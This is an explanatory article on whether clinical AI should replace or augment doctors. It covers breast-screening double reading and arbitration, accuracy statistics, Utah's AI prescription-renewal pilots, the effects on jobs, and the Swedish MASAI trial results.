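# Should clinical AI replace or augment doctors? Second reads, referral, oversight and the training of future clinicians

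## How a diagnosis is checked, and where a model can enter

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in a medical image, a test result or a written case and returns a finding, such as a probability of cancer or a list of likely diseases. Some people expect it to replace clinicians at certain tasks, with no doctor reviewing the result. Others expect it to augment clinicians, who would still decide each case with its help. Doctors already check one another's diagnoses through second readings, referrals and the supervision of trainees, and a model's effect on patients depends a good deal on which of these checks it joins or removes.

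Breast screening is a good place to start because screening programmes count their errors more carefully than most of medicine does. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also reports that the evidence of benefit from AI is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy.

### One mammogram and its readers

The NHS invites women in England to breast screening every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women. A reader therefore looks at the images of more than a hundred healthy women for each cancer found.

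Suppose a 58-year-old woman attends breast screening. A radiographer X-rays each breast from two angles. A few days later a mammography reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, compares the images with her earlier ones and records the result as normal or suspicious. A second reader then examines the same images. The national guidance for readers, *Breast screening* (2024), makes this double reading mandatory. Hiding the first reader's result from the second is optional, and even where a service hides it, the paperwork can reveal it. If the second reader knows the first result, the two opinions are less independent than they appear.

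If both readers clear the images, the woman gets a normal result, usually within two weeks. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate cases where both readers saw something suspicious, which adds considerably to the workload but is meant to call fewer women back. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five British services. The three that arbitrated only disagreements sent 2.7% to 3.9% of women to arbitration, and the two that arbitrated every suspicion sent 5.6% and 12.1%.

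Recall means an appointment at an assessment clinic for more X-rays or an ultrasound scan. A doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue for a pathologist to examine, only if these tests leave cancer suspected. Germany's programme is similar, but if either radiologist suspects cancer, both readers discuss the case with a head radiologist at a conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 German women. The conferences recalled about a third of the women they discussed, a quarter of the recalled women had a biopsy, and six in ten biopsies found cancer.

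### Counting errors in 10,000 women

One set of breast screening figures illustrates the basic measures of accuracy. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed screens from 2012 to 2014 at 22 English centres, including those of 315,395 women who had attended before. For every 10,000 of these women, both readers wanted to recall 237, and they disagreed about 276. After arbitration, the programme recalled 301, of whom 89 had breast cancer. Another 20 women had an interval cancer, which is a cancer that doctors diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. Interval cancers are the closest a programme has to a count of the cancers it missed, although some grow so fast that nothing was visible at the time of the screen.

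| | Cancer found at this screen or before the next | No cancer found in that time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 89 | 212 | 301 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,679 | 9,699 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, which is 89 of 109, or 82%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, which is 9,679 of 9,891, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 89 of 301, or 30%. The process clears 98% of healthy women, yet 70% of the women it recalls are healthy, because healthy women outnumber women with the disease by about 90 to 1.

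Sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. At the next screen, three years later, the programme found cancer in a further 67 of the 10,000. If those count as misses too, sensitivity drops from 82% to 51%, even though the readers' decisions are the same. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter count, so its sensitivities near 50% do not mean that readers overlook half of all visible cancers.

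In the same study, arbitration raised the specificity of two human readers from 91.3% to 96.5% and lowered their sensitivity from 55.7% to 48.0% across 45,602 women screened in London. An arbitrator sees only the cases that at least one reader has flagged, so cannot add a cancer that both readers missed. Arbitration is meant to spare healthy women a recall, but it also leaves some women with an early cancer without one.

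Most screening in the United States has no second reader or arbitrator. One radiologist reads the mammogram and recalls the woman if it looks suspicious. Benchmarks that RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, published for tomosynthesis (an X-ray technique that images the breast in thin layers) give 8.3% abnormal readings and 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations. For 10,000 women that is 830 recalls and 58 cancers, a positive predictive value of 7%. The extra reader and the arbitrator don't explain the whole gap with Britain. American women usually attend every year or two, so fewer cancers build up between visits, and American radiologists recall more readily. But the difference in checking matters for anyone installing a model, because if the model flags too many women, London has arbitrators to overrule it and an American clinic has only the one radiologist.

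A model gives each mammogram a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which a score counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so a model's sensitivity figure means little without the threshold used. Kelly and colleagues set their threshold using images from 2016, then ran the model at two London services in 2023 without affecting patients' care. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

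Researchers who replace a reader with a model often test only whether the new arrangement is no worse than the old one. In these non-inferiority studies, they set a margin in advance and check that any loss is smaller than that, allowing for chance. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with a model and chose a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with the model, with an uncertainty range from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 higher, well within the margin. Specificity in the London study also rose slightly, but another model could pass the same test while roughly tripling the false alarms. Among the 9,891 women without cancer in the table, a five-point drop in specificity would mean 495 extra recalls on top of the present 212.

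### Referral and supervision

Most patients are seen outside screening programmes. For example, a man may show his general practitioner (GP) a mole that has darkened over several months. The GP looks at it, asks how it has changed, and either reassures him or refers him to a dermatologist. The dermatologist examines the mole through a lit magnifying lens and may cut it out, in which case a pathologist examines the tissue.

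Three doctors have now nominally checked one mole, but the dermatologist sees only the people the GP sends. If the GP had reassured the man, no other doctor would have looked at the mole unless he came back. Referral is therefore better at correcting a GP's excess caution than a GP's misses, whereas in double reading both readers see all 10,000 women. The specialist also has better instruments and more practice with the disease than the GP, while a second mammography reader with similar training has neither advantage over the first.

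Supervision is another kind of check. At night in a teaching hospital, a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, may be the only person available to read a head scan. The resident writes a provisional report, and the emergency team acts on it. In the morning a senior radiologist reviews the scan, corrects the report if necessary and signs it. The senior radiologist has usually read the resident's conclusion first, so this is hardly an independent opinion. But the review includes scans the resident called normal, and the senior radiologist takes responsibility for the final report. The resident also learns from seeing which findings were changed.

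In English breast screening, a trainee can record a reading of a real case, but the system does not count that reading towards the result. A new consultant radiologist must have read at least 5,000 cases as a trainee before arbitrating alone, and every qualified reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year.

### Where a model can enter

A model can sort cases before a clinician reads them. Italian medical societies want AI to choose which mammograms go to one radiologist and which to two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The equivalent in a GP's surgery would be software that grades photographs of moles and helps decide who sees a dermatologist.

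A model can mark the images while the radiologist is reading them, so that the radiologist still makes the decision but has the model's marks in view. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis of such strategies, calls this a concurrent overlay.

The German software that Eisemann and colleagues studied does part of its work after the radiologist has read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist calls the mammogram normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert with the region outlined, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the alert. Other researchers have added a model as a third reader after two human readers, as in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

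Warren and colleagues replaced one of the two human readers with a model, leaving one human reader, the model and the arbitrators. The model could not be used for 8.7% of the women, including those with breast implants. These women would still need two human readers. England's screening software also requires a reason for every recall, and Kelly and colleagues note that their model does not provide one.

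Finally, a model can replace all readers, for some cases or for every case. The German software labels a little over half of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists in the study read those too, and found 45 cancers among 262,055 of them, but Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read them. The programme could adopt this approach without changing the software, by dropping its rule that a person looks at every image. The software's label would then be the result rather than a hint. Doctors and technologists publicly disagree about whether medicine should go this far.

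In July 2026 the European Commission's guidelines favoured double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and advised against replacing two readers with one reader using AI. The Commission's experts rated the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. In recommendations by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025, *ESR Essentials*), the European Society of Breast Imaging treats the software as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule.

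### Image classifiers and language models

Every screening tool above is an image classifier. Engineers train the model on many images with known outcomes, and it learns to turn a new image into a score, often with a box around the suspicious area. The task is narrow, and its answer can nearly always be checked, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will show who had cancer. That is why we can fill in a table like the one for 10,000 women.

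A large language model can take a written case, with the patient's history, examination and blood results, and produce a list of possible diagnoses and a plan for further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes perceptual tasks, in which software flags findings in an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician has to pull together scattered information. Open-ended reasoning is harder to score because several plans may be acceptable and the reference standard is often the judgement of a panel of doctors. A language model that advises on referral still has an operating point, which is its threshold for recommending referral, but perhaps no one set it deliberately.

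The two kinds of model also tend to enter diagnosis at different points. Classifiers suit the second read, where thousands of similar images need the same yes-or-no decision. The work of language models is closer to that of a GP, or a resident writing up a case at night. Schiaffino and colleagues found no clinical use of language models in breast imaging as of August 2025. Good results from one kind of model are weak evidence about the other.

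Health services are making these choices under pressure. Warren and colleagues put the United Kingdom's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. In November 2026 England launched a three-year trial of AI in breast screening that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. A model that did half the readings would relieve current doctors, but it would also take away half the cases on which they keep up their skill and some of those from which their successors would have learned. So we should ask whether an arrangement gives patients the best care today, and whether a health service could sustain it for a generation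 with enough doctors still able to tell when the model is wrong.

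## What counts as replacing a doctor

A model that took over half the readings in breast screening would replace doctors in one sense and help them in another. People who disagree about whether AI will replace doctors often mean different things by "replace". Some mean taking over a task, such as measuring a lump on a scan. Others mean taking over a whole case, such as deciding that a patient is healthy, and others mean taking over a job. A model replaces a clinician at a task or a case if the clinician would otherwise have done the work and no clinician reviews the result.

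### Tasks, cases and jobs

Suppose a chest scan shows a nodule, a small round lump in the lung. A radiologist measures it, compares it with last year's scan, looks over the rest of the chest and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy. If software measures the nodule and the radiologist uses its figure unchecked, the software has replaced her at that task. She still decides about the biopsy, so the software augments her on the case as a whole. It would replace her on the whole case if it classified the scan as normal and the hospital sent out the result without anyone opening the images.

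A job is a set of tasks and cases that an employer pays someone to do. At this level, software replaces radiologists if hospitals employ fewer of them than they otherwise would. Whether that happens depends on budgets and the number of patients as well as on how good the software is.

A screening programme that drops one of its two readers gives a different answer at each level. If a model does the second reading, as in the London study by Warren and colleagues, it replaces a clinician at that task, because nobody repeats the reading. The woman's case still belongs to people, because the first reader and the arbitrators remain. (Sweden's MASAI trial dropped the second reader only for women whom a model rated as lower risk.)

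The effect on jobs is harder to work out. England does 2.15 million screens a year, and each is read twice, for a total of 4.3 million readings. A model that did the second reading for all but the 8.7% of women it could not handle would take over about 1.96 million readings, or 46%. Each reader must read at least 5,000 screening cases a year, so there is enough work for at most 860 readers today and about 470 with the model. But many of these readers are radiologists who also run assessment clinics and read other scans. Because radiologists are in short supply, hospitals would probably use the freed hours to fill gaps before they cut any posts.

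Other writers draw the line by who is responsible. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, defines augmentation as AI giving recommendations while clinicians "retain full responsibility for interpretation and action". In full automation, AI carries out a medical task without ongoing oversight by a clinician. The review places clinical tasks on a spectrum between the two, with paperwork moving towards automation while diagnosis and surgical planning remain assisted. In most hospitals the doctor responsible for a case also examined it, so the two ways of drawing the line give the same answer, but they give different answers when a doctor is responsible for work she has barely seen.

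### A doctor who only signs

An AI model has replaced a doctor on a case if the doctor would have signed its report even if it had been wrong. To review a report, the doctor has to look at the evidence and be able to change the result. A radiologist who signs 300 AI-written reports an hour has 12 seconds for each. Her legal responsibility for them makes the arrangement look like augmentation, but whether she can review them depends on the case. She may have time to confirm an obvious wrist fracture, but not to search a chest scan made up of several hundred images.

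The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, use its software to renew prescriptions. It also covers doctors similar to this one, whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who have no direct contact with the patient. The state promises not to enforce its rules on professional conduct against them for lending their names in this way, so a doctor's name on one of these prescriptions is not evidence that a doctor considered it.

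### Utah's prescription programme

In January 2026, Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, which uses AI to renew prescriptions. It covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state has since removed one. The list includes antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinner apixaban, but excludes controlled substances. The software may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

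A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, then asks whether the drug is working, whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies, and whether any blood tests are overdue. It also checks for dangerous combinations with her other drugs. If everything fits the guidelines, the software approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

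Doctors' checks decrease over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of each month's renewals.

In the first phase, the software replaces the doctor at several tasks, such as taking the history and checking for interactions, but a doctor still decides each case. In the second, the doctor can find a mistake only after the pharmacy has the prescription. In the third, the software replaces the doctor for at least nine renewals in ten. This might still fall short of full automation as Oettl and colleagues define it, because someone oversees the system by checking a sample of renewals, but no doctor looks at the renewals outside that sample.

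In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients who keep refilling without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Doctronic's proposal describes the same work as repetitive administration and notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The two sides disagree about whether a renewal needs clinical judgment. The board has a careful doctor in mind, while the company is describing common practice among busy ones. If busy doctors mostly approve refills without reviewing them, the software's questions are an improvement, but if they mostly reassess the patient, patients lose a doctor's reassessment in the third phase.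 A fair test would compare the software with doctors' ordinary renewals.

The state declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, but this answers the objection only for the first phase. For the later phases, the state relies on a rule that the software must show consistent safety before checking is relaxed.

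Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them accepted the renewal. Doctors also judged 31% of the software's refusals too cautious.

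At those rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would accept about 22. In the third phase, doctors sampling 5–10% of renewals would see one or two of those 22. The other 20 or so patients would not necessarily be harmed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, rates the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild and reports that doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other.

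But the sample was small, and the doctors worked from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewing doctor would not have known about it either, so their conclusions could match and still be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's contract requires it to report how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with a second company, Legion, whose renewal software must hand off any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidal thinking. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first phase and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's early results would fall short of both thresholds, even on the more generous count of 97%.

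A third pilot goes beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams to adults based on facial photographs and answers to a set of questions. It chooses among treatments that doctors have approved in advance and does not handle severe acne. With a renewal, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and picked the drug. This app does both, so in the pilot's later phases it replaces the doctor for the whole case, though for a mild disease and a low-risk treatment.

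| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews every case after issue | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
| Nolla, first prescriptions for acne | 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, since the state had left most measures of benefit to later phases. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so its results cover only software with a doctor behind every decision. The pilot's legal basis is also unsettled. State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according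 to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, but a state cannot waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### A clinic with no specialist

Doctronic justifies its proposal by pointing to a shortage of doctors. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and some counties have no providers at all. If nobody would have read a scan or considered a prescription, a model that does so doesn't replace anyone. It augments someone only if a nurse or general doctor at the clinic uses its output to make a decision.

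The right comparison is then with no reading at all, which lowers the standard a model has to meet but doesn't remove it. Suppose a remote clinic X-rays 1,000 people, of whom 20 have a serious lung disease, and its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The model would find 16 of the 20, all of whom the clinic would otherwise have missed, but it would also flag 98 healthy people. If the nearest hospital is an hour away and has appointments free, most people would think this a good trade. If the hospital is two days away, or has no treatment to offer, the 98 wasted journeys matter more.

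Claims that patients have no alternative to the AI should also be checked. Doctronic itself offers $39 video visits with any of more than 100 doctors in Utah, so a patient in a county without a doctor can still reach one if she has $39 and an internet connection. And a model brought into a clinic that has no radiologist can still replace one later, if the health authority stops trying to recruit a radiologist because the model is there.

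### Where the profession draws the line

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national organisation of American doctors, prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence". In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society on the role of doctors. Its central claim, quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, is that individual tasks will change but "the physician's enduring responsibilities remain remarkably stable". Those responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgement and making sure that others use the technology responsibly. The framework also leaves doctors to weigh competing risks and fit decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals, in a passage quoted in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026).

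So the AMA is fairly willing to let machines take over tasks, but not whole cases or the doctor's job. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That position is safe for GPs but less comfortable for radiologists and pathologists, who spend much of the day interpreting tests. The AMA could also hold it however much is automated, because it could reclassify whatever a machine learns to do as something other than medicine.

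The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, holds that AI should "complement, not supplant" clinicians' judgement. In a letter to Utah's licensing board, the College (2026) opposed prescription renewals without a doctor "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, and it wanted doctors to keep an oversight role even then. It also argued that agreement with doctors does not prove safety, and that researchers should check whether the software misses important problems, wrongly refuses drugs or does worse for some groups of patients. These are good tests, though few health services have applied them to the renewals that doctors already issue.

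Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is less sure that doctors will get to decide. Discussing his book *A Giant Leap* in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he called it "almost a sure thing" that AI could do a fair amount of primary care more cheaply and conveniently. He expects high-stakes decisions and bad news to stay with people for the foreseeable future. But he suspects doctors call their relationship with patients sacred partly because it flatters them, and he notes that customers gave up bank tellers and travel agents with little regret. On this view, care without a doctor competes on price, and patients choose. Some may end up with a cheaper, less trained person who relies on AI for medical knowledge.

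Wachter argues that if software takes the patients with simple high blood pressure, a GP will see only hard cases and lose the easy appointments that gave some relief. AI can therefore make a doctor's job worse without removing it. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues go further than Wachter in the medical journal JAMA, predicting that by 2030 AI alone will outperform doctors who use AI at some medical work.

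### Hinton's forecast

The best-known prediction about doctors' jobs dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". According to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026), his reason was that algorithms would soon read medical images better than doctors. In Wachter's retelling, Hinton thought it obvious that nobody would need new radiologists in five years. The advice combines a claim about a task, that software will read images better, with a claim about jobs, that hospitals will then stop needing radiologists.

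The claim about jobs was wrong on that timescale. The United Kingdom still has too few radiologists, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortage will grow by 2028. Wachter says that at UCSF "we cannot hire radiologists fast enough", and that the radiologists already there are asking for more help from AI. He adds that if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, there would have been no new radiologists by 2021.

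Radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. O'Donnell and Jones count about 2,920 of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect for a labour market of its size. Employers there made about one hire for every four job postings over the past year, at a median pay of about $142,000. O'Donnell and Jones both run programmes that prepare people for health care jobs, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. Software that reads images would not replace technologists, because they don't interpret scans. Still, their shortage suggests that hospitals want to do more imaging than they can staff.

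The shortages of radiologists are good evidence that AI has not made radiologists unnecessary, but we can't infer from them how many more radiologists hospitals would have hired without it. A shortfall is the gap between the number of radiologists a country has and the number it is thought to need. It can widen while the number of radiologists grows, if demand grows faster, or because too few doctors trained or too many retired.

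### Why automating tasks need not cut jobs

The number of radiologists a hospital needs is roughly the number of patients multiplied by the radiologist time each one takes, divided by the hours each radiologist works. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading images and the rest on biopsies, meetings with surgeons and teaching. Software that cuts reading time by 40% then cuts the time per patient by 20%. If the number of patients stays the same, the hospital needs 20% fewer radiologists. But if faster results lead doctors to order scans for 25% more patients, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

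Rules, such as England's on double reading, can also protect jobs after the software is good enough to do the work. Liability has a similar effect, because a hospital that doesn't know who would pay for a model's mistake has a reason to keep a radiologist's signature on the report, even if she adds little to its accuracy. Doctronic's contract leaves injured patients free to sue the company, but the American College of Physicians considers responsibility for harm unresolved. Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment all need settling before AI care can spread widely.

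Any of these protections could end. In the example above, software that did all the reading would halve the time per patient, so the number of patients would have to double to save every job. If the software also took over some of the other duties, demand would have to grow even more. Utah lifted its legal barrier for Doctronic with a single contract. The ten years of demand for radiologists came when software was weaker and rules were stricter.

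Wachter thinks that doctors "may be overlearning the example from radiology", and sees a probable threat to radiology and pathology over 10 to 15 years. He compares this to driverless cars, which covered millions of miles with a person watching from the driver's seat before the company removed that person. Each car added during such testing requires more drivers, so the number of drivers could have risen until shortly before the company stopped needing them. Utah's pilot programs have the same design. Doctronic needs a doctor for every renewal in its first phase, and for one in ten or twenty in its third.

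## Second reads: what an independent opinion adds

If England dropped one of the two people who read each mammogram, it would save about two million readings a year. The harm to patients would depend on how much the second reader was adding. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. A second reader can only add cancers that the first one missed, so a model that misses the same cancers as the first reader could add less than the radiologist it replaces, even if it is more accurate.

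### Eighty cancers and two readers

Suppose 80 women at a screening service have breast cancer. A radiologist flags 60 of them and misses 20, while a model flags 64 and misses 16, or a fifth. If their misses are independent, the cancers the radiologist misses are no harder for the model than the rest. The model then misses a fifth of those 20, which is 4, so together they flag 76. But if the model flags the same 60 women as the radiologist plus four others, together they flag only 64, and the radiologist adds nothing to the model.

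Suppose that the arbitrators then dismiss a quarter of the cancers that only one reader flagged, and none of those that both flagged.

| | Both flag | Only one flags | At least one flags | Left after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 48 | 28 | 76 | 69 |
| Model catches everything the radiologist does | 60 | 4 | 64 | 63 |

Independent readers disagree more often, so they lose more cancers at arbitration, and their lead over the overlapping pair shrinks from 12 cancers to 6. If the arbitrators dismissed half of the cancers flagged by only one reader, both pairs would end with 62. If they dismissed three quarters, the independent pair would end with 55, fewer than the radiologist flagged alone. An independent opinion therefore helps only if arbitrators are fairly willing to act on it.

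Independence also leads to more disagreements about healthy women. Suppose the radiologist flags 4% of them and the model flags 6%. If these false alarms are independent, then out of every 10,000 healthy women, 976 are flagged by at least one reader and only 24 by both. The arbitrators have to review the other 952, mixed in with the 28 women who have cancer.

### Why readers miss the same cancers

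Real pairs of readers fall between the two rows of the table. In the London data, Kelly and colleagues found that their model alone flagged 61% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed at the screen or within 39 months. In nearly the same group of women, Warren and colleagues found that the model, the first human reader or both flagged 65.4%. First readers across all five British services flagged 43.7%. If London's first readers were typical and their misses were independent of the model's, the pair would have flagged about 78%. The actual 65.4% is much closer to the 61% that complete overlap would give.

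Much of this overlap arises because no reader, human or AI, can find a cancer that is not yet visible on the images. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer, in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. In 82 of the women, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. If 12 of the 80 cancers in the worked example were invisible, any pair of readers could flag at most 68. A radiologist and a model whose misses were independent among the visible cancers would flag 67 or 68 of them, well short of 76.

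A model trained on radiologists' reports may learn to miss the same things they do. To try to prevent this, the company behind Transpara, the software used in Lång and colleagues' trial, trained it partly on earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed.

There is good evidence that models catch some cancers that radiologists miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that a system set to flag 3% of examinations flagged 344 of 1,812 interval cancers, or 19%. The system also failed to flag almost as large a share of the cancers that screening had found, so neither the software nor the radiologists could replace the other.

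A more accurate model does not always add more to a radiologist's reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old and a new version of one product. The new version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. The improvement was in cancers that radiologists were already finding, which matters a great deal if the model reads alone but much less if it reads beside a radiologist.

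### Prompts for a single reader

Computer-aided detection, the older software for mammograms, marked suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. In the United States, Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammogram reading with and without this software and found that it brought little or no gain in accuracy.

One likely reason is the number of false marks. Warren and colleagues cite a British study from 2005 in which the software made 1.59 false marks per woman. That is 15,900 false marks for every 10,000 women, of whom perhaps 100 have cancer. A radiologist who has to dismiss more than a hundred false marks for each cancer will probably dismiss some correct marks too, while one who trusts the marks may search the unmarked areas less carefully, which is a form of automation bias. The Google model in the London study made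 0.12 false marks per healthy woman, or about 1,200 for every 10,000.

Marks from modern models may therefore do better. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled two studies in which radiologists saw a model's marks while reading scans. The radiologists found 31% more cancers with the marks, but the uncertainty range ran from 10% fewer to 91% more.

### The Swedish randomised trial

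The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomised 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. In double reading, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew every score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

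Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The reading counts below come from Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of the first 80,020 women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
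| Readings, including consensus meetings | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presented this as 12% fewer interval cancers, as did AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The trial does not establish that reduction, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The AI group had about 2 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, with a range from 7 fewer to 3 more.

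The trial does show non-inferiority. The researchers had set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 18%, so the method passed, though not by much. To show a reduction, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1. According to the trial's report, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the trial "was not powered to show superiority". By a standard calculation, researchers would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

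The 20% margin is a value judgement as well as a statistical choice. Lång and colleagues set it by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. At Sweden's rates, it would allow up to 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women if AI nearly halved that workload. A country that would otherwise have to screen women less often might accept this trade-off, but one with plenty of radiologists might reasonably refuse it.

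The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but only interval cancers count as misses here, so sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't become less common. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the rise comes from these extra detections. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%.

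Whether the extra detections helped the women depends on what would have happened if those cancers had been missed. Some would have caused symptoms or been found at a later screen, when they were larger. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and treating them does only harm. Among the first 80,020 women, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group, of which 19 were invasive and 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In the full trial, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the expert panel took as a sign of real benefit.

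The interval cancers suggest the same. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than about two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). But Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and they come from a single round of screening. The next round would be a better test, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, the women in that group should have fewer cancers left to find.

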